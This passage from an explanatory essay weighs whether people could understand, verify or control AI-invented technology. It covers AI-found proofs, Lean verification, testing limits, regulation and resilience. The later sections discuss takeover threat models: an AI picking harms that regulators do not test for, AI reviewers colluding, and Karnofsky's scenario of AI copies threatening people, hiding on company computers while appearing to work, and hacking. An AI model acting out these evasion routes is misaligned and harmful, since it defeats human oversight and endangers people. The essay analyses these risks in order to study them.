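*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less of the formula than Tao's derivation does. It gives simple properties that account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula, but leaves the numbers in front of those combinations as an open problem. Tao's derivation produces the numbers as well. Someone who knew only the weaker explanation might have concluded that much of the formula was beyond understanding, even though a better one already existed.

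### Proofs that experts could follow

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how many times a computer must read its data to answer a yes-or-no question. It implies, roughly, that for most inputs a quantum computer can't do this with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew it after Paata Ivanishvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

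In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture, which had been open for years, with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, another proof-checking program, certified the proof. Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

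Proofs found by humans can also be much easier to understand than to find. *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, by Aaronson, discusses a short proof by the mathematician Hao Huang. Other researchers had spent years or decades in total looking for one, and Aaronson estimates that finding it was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than completely understanding it. If AI finds many such proofs, it could become far better than humans at solving problems while humans could still understand its solutions.

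A third result from 2026 concerns multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. The standard method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that researchers can extend a fast method for small matrices to larger ones by dividing the larger ones into blocks. But the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams told the magazine that a person would find it hard to look at even a 100-by-100 matrix and think of the best method.

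In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying very large n × n matrices in about n²·²⁵ steps. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the standard method. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that outside researchers have since re-proved this result. In November, OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, with the exponent formalized in Lean, that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. The outside re-proofs do not cover the 2.25 limit.

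Re-proving a result is better evidence of understanding than checking it line by line, because the researchers have to construct the argument themselves. But mathematicians usually want to understand more, such as why the answer is 9/4 and whether the reason helps with other problems. People can reproduce a correct proof before anyone has a good answer to such questions.

### The medallists' warning

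In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

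In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a good sign that someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians would then discuss the idea, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until it could appear in a textbook. The medallists say that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without writing them up properly or separating out the new methods. They fear that producing true-or-false answers faster and faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

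They warn mainly about the time and effort that explanation needs, and don't argue that AI proofs are impossible to understand. They say that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, and that those mathematicians may be too few or may lose interest. This supports the weaker form of premise 5, since results could remain unexplained because nobody had done the work.

Some mathematicians disagree with the declaration, which had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers published his reasons for not signing it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters but thinks its form has always changed. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and fills thousands of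 pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He suggests that interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take "a village of mathematicians".

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades, so mathematicians had time to learn its parts as others produced them. An AI could deliver a proof of the same length in days, and mathematicians would then have to learn it from the beginning.

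### What people had to work with

In most of these cases, people found explanations without much help from the machine. The detector search produced only settings for mirrors and lasers, and the evolved circuit came with no explanation. An AI that simply refused to explain an invention might therefore not keep people ignorant of how it worked for long.

But the people who studied these results had the complete design and could test it as often as they liked. Krenn and colleagues could remove a mirror from a simulated detector and see what changed. Schut and colleagues could look inside AlphaZero's network. Alpöge posted the Jacobian counterexample publicly. An AI seeking power would have reason to keep its designs secret, and people who saw only what a device did would find it much harder to explain how it worked. Even if they captured one, it might contain parts whose only purpose was to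 mislead them.

The cases are also not a random sample. A famous conjecture attracts more expert attention than an ordinary radio chip, and nobody counts the machine-made designs that engineers use without trying to explain them. The systems involved were less capable than a superintelligence would be, so later inventions could be harder to understand.

The Jacobian counterexample took about a day to explain, but parts of a 100-cell circuit were still unexplained years later. The counterexample used algebra that mathematicians already knew, while the circuit depended on physical details of one chip that nobody had recorded. An AI that invented new machines would often work with such details, so the circuit may be a better guide than the proofs to how well people would understand those machines.

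## What people could still control without understanding

Premise 6 is that people cannot foresee, check or counter what they cannot understand. But people already depend on many things they don't understand. Most patients don't know how antibiotics kill bacteria, and most drivers don't know how their car's braking software works.

One reply is that someone else usually understands these things. If a car's brakes behave oddly in cold weather, the manufacturer's engineers can find out why and change the software, but there might be no engineers who could do the same for an AI's invention.

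The other reply is that long use has shown what many poorly understood things do, while a new invention has no such record. Millions of people had taken aspirin before anyone could explain how it worked. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case, while a million patients would probably include about 100.

Learning from use works best when the harm comes quickly and has an obvious cause. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several Comets broke up in flight in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabin. Over the past 50 years, airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold. People were much slower to act on asbestos, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear.

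Tests before release can also mislead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes the company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to the essay, such failures are hard to anticipate, which is a major reason people still mostly use simple models where mistakes are dangerous. People can therefore turn down a technology because they can't predict what it will do, though this is harder when a competitor already uses it.

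### Proofs nobody has followed

People can sometimes check something without understanding it. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that solutions to many technical design problems, like many mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to verify.

Proof checkers such as Lean are the best example. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. It makes no difference how long the proof is, who wrote it or whether anyone has read it. People only have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine, and check that the theorem states what they wanted to know.

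People can easily ask for a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose programmers want an AI to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, along with a proof that it works. If they ask only for a proof that the output is always in increasing order, the AI could write a program that returns an empty list every time. They also need a proof that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Proving both shows that the program sorts correctly, even if nobody understands how.

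Engineers could use this method on the mysterious processor from the first section. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test, but one proof could show that the design multiplies every pair correctly. The proof would apply only to the design, so it wouldn't show that the factory had made the chip properly, or that the chip didn't overheat or give off radio signals.

### A material that passes every test

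A proof has to establish one exact statement. Nobody can write a complete statement of everything a physical object must not do.

Suppose an AI designs a roof coating that never needs cleaning. Regulators put it through 200 tests, which cover its strength, how it burns, whether it irritates the skin and whether it poisons the rainwater that runs off it. It passes them all, and builders put it on ten million roofs. After eight years in the sun, the coating begins to shed particles too small to see. Rain washes them into the soil, where they break down a nutrient that crops need, and harvests fall. The test results were all correct, but none of the tests checked the coating's effect on soil because nobody had thought of it.

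Understanding helps people decide which tests to add. If chemists had known that the coating stays clean because its surface speeds up a reaction that breaks down dirt, they would have had a reason to test what else it might break down.

Something similar happened with CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers liked them because they hardly reacted with anything. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that, for the same reason, CFCs would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They predicted the damage about a decade before other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But by 1974 people had been using CFCs for some 40 years, so even when people understand a material, they may not ask the right question in time.

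Understanding matters most when a test would be too dangerous to run. In 1946, physicists calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. But experts can get such calculations wrong. As Nielsen recounts, the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

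Builders could have tried the coating on 100 roofs for ten years before using it everywhere. Small trials like this limit the damage from effects that are local and fairly quick. But 100 roofs might shed too few particles for anyone to notice a change in the soil.

The harm in this example is an accident. An AI that wanted to harm people could choose an effect that wasn't on the list. Suppose a material could do serious harm in 1,000 ways, and regulators test for 950 of them. If the material has one harmful effect, which is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the tests have a 95% chance of catching it. But an AI that knows which tests the regulators use can pick one of the other 50 effects, and the tests will miss it. Keeping some of the tests secret would help, but only against effects that the regulators had thought of.

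### Asking another AI

People could ask a second AI to look for dangers they had missed. If it warned that the particles would damage soil, they could test this by mixing some into a pot of soil, even if they couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. A report of no dangers is much harder to check, because the AI may have searched badly or may be hiding what it found.

Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If they learned from the same data and overlook the same things, that chance could still be 20%.

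AI reviewers might also side with the AI whose work they are reviewing. Holden Karnofsky of Cold Takes thinks AI systems would be especially likely to overpower humanity if the ones people relied on for help were secretly coordinating with the rest. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people could use the systems they still controlled to narrow the gap, even if those systems were less sophisticated. If several powerful systems were competing, people might also form alliances with some of them. Since AI systems could either help people or collude against them, it would be unwise to rely on AI reviewers alone.

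### Limits on what people may build

Another safeguard is to forbid dangerous technologies, which can work when scientists see the danger early. *Mirror bacteria* would be copies of ordinary bacteria in which every molecule was the mirror image of the natural one. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nielsen (2025) reports in *ASI existential risk* that many of the scientists working towards mirror life publicly gave up the work and explained why.

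They could do this because they knew enough biology to foresee the problem. Nobody can ban a technology by name before anyone has thought of it. A government could instead ban everything that experts don't understand, but that rule would have kept aspirin off the market for more than 70 years.

Governments could also restrict the AI systems that invent such technologies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these restrictions have significant drawbacks and fail easily. Controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available systems are at most a few months behind the best ones. A single discovery that made AI cheaper to train could defeat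 the controls.

Restrictions can also block useful technology. The US government once tried to limit the spread of encryption software, arguing that it would help criminals. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed these limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Limits inside an AI system have a similar weakness. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic data, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. The model was then very bad at designing viruses that infect humans. But the developers released it openly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily undo the precaution with further training.

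Limits on physical steps are probably more durable. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic genetic material and tracking dangerous substances, which would help whether or not an AI was involved. An inspector can refuse to release a substance without understanding the machine someone wants to build with it. But the inspector has to know the substance is dangerous, and an unfamiliar technology might use only ordinary materials.

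### Preparing for any kind of harm

*Resilience* is a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They see alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals, as only one of several defences.

People can build resilience without knowing where the harm will come from. A hospital with its own generator can keep working through a power cut, whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or a machine nobody understands. Nielsen compares this to fire safety, where people rely on building codes, alarms and fire brigades rather than trying to make matches that can't start a dangerous fire. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014.

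The expense is one weakness. Suppose a power company could spend $10 million on equipment that would prevent $50 million of expected damage from blackouts. If $45 million of that damage would fall on its customers, the company would save only $5 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy the equipment. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI safety in general has this problem. Many people benefit from a robust system but only a few pay for it, so too few people invest in it. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations agree in advance how they will respond together.

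Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far. Resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is not good at providing. Restricting a few AI companies is politically easier.

Preparations may also take too long. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do most of what people assume AI can't. If so, defences that take 20 years to build will come too late, though others, such as backup generators, take far less time.

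Resilience measures also have to suit the kind of harm. A generator would not help farmers whose soil was losing its nutrients. Stored food would give them time, but if the damage were worldwide and nobody could reverse it, any reserve would eventually run out. An AI that was attacking people on purpose could also target the reserves first.

### Power to and power over

People could lose control of technology they didn't understand in two ways. An AI might use it against them, or the world might become too complex for them to steer. Bales distinguishes two meanings of power that help separate these cases. *Power over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Power to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, which is close to what "power" has meant so far.

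One agent can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any, as in Tarsney's pizza example. The argument for instrumental convergence is about this kind of power, so it does not by itself show that people will lose power when AI gains it.

Bales describes three ways people could lose power. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over them. In *incapacitation*, people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

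An AI with technology that people couldn't counter might not bother to dominate them. It would have reason to control people only if it needed their work or feared their interference, and a sufficiently advanced AI might do neither. It could still incapacitate them by taking the land and energy they live on, which Bales considers much more likely if the AI's goals are open-ended. Bales thinks the case for such extreme outcomes is speculative and the question remains open.

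In the second case, people might use AI in so many areas that they struggle to understand the world and meaningfully shape it. This wouldn't require any AI to seize anything. Bales mentions this possibility but doesn't explore it.

For example, a city might run its water, electricity, transport and food supply on 100 systems designed by AI. Each system passes its own tests, but together they form 4,950 pairs, and nobody can predict how a change to one will affect the others. The council could legally switch off any of them but doesn't dare. Residents may live very comfortably and still have almost no say in how the city develops.

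Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are becoming able to guard against the risks. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of May 2010, an earlier example of how automated systems can affect one another. Markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes and soon recovered most of it, but regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation.

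Checking each machine separately helps much less with something as complex as a city than with a single hostile machine. People might be able to stop a hostile machine by knowing only one thing about it, such as the temperature at which it fails, but to control a city they need to understand it well enough to predict the effects of their changes.

### Dangerous technology in anyone's hands

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the debate pays too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. He thinks the main danger is the power that advanced science and technology would give to whoever had them, human or machine. He points out that even a completely obedient superintelligence could do great damage if it worked for a doomsday cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which made nerve gas in the 1990s.

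Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of the world can nearly always do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to computer chips and helped make nuclear weapons possible. He worries most about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that one person or a small group could use to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one, but he expects a superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery of such recipes.

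A recipe for ruin wouldn't have to be hard to understand, and it would be more dangerous if anyone could follow it. People can also understand a technology without being able to counter it. Physicists understand nuclear weapons well, but no country can reliably stop a large missile attack.

Nielsen suspects that making AI systems obedient can increase the danger, because obedient systems are more attractive to customers and investors, so companies build more powerful ones sooner. He would rather people strengthened institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He thinks preventing AI systems from going rogue is worthwhile, but only part of making the world safe.

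People have adapted to more destructive technology before. Nielsen admits that people in 5000 BCE would probably have expected disaster if they had imagined everyone having 1,000 times as much destructive power. Laws and governments improved instead, though he doubts that they will improve fast enough this time. He also considers the existing arguments on both sides weak, partly because a superintelligence isn't needed to find any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail.

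Much depends on whether a discovery helps attackers more than defenders. Starting a fire is easier than protecting a city from one. But Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that programs have long been far better than unaided people at finding software security flaws. These programs are freely available to criminals, yet they became important tools for defence, partly because defenders have better access to the software they are testing. Nielsen's argument is therefore more convincing for some technologies than for others.

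### Takeover without superhuman inventions

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity. His argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first system with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions.

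People could still try to switch off the computers. To prevent this, the AI systems would need a safe base, which they might get by persuading or threatening people into buying property for them. They could also stay on a company's computers and appear to do their usual work. From there they could break into other computers, build robots and develop new weapons. Human researchers could in principle have developed the weapons in this scenario too.

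Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, so the argument shows only what might happen if they did. The argument is weaker if the systems have conflicting goals or if people notice the preparations early. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions and civil wars can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

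If Karnofsky is right, technology beyond human understanding could be enough to make a hostile AI dangerous, but the AI could also be dangerous without it. People might understand every machine the AI systems used and still lose because the systems had more workers, money and weapons, just as a small army can lose to a larger one with the same rifles.
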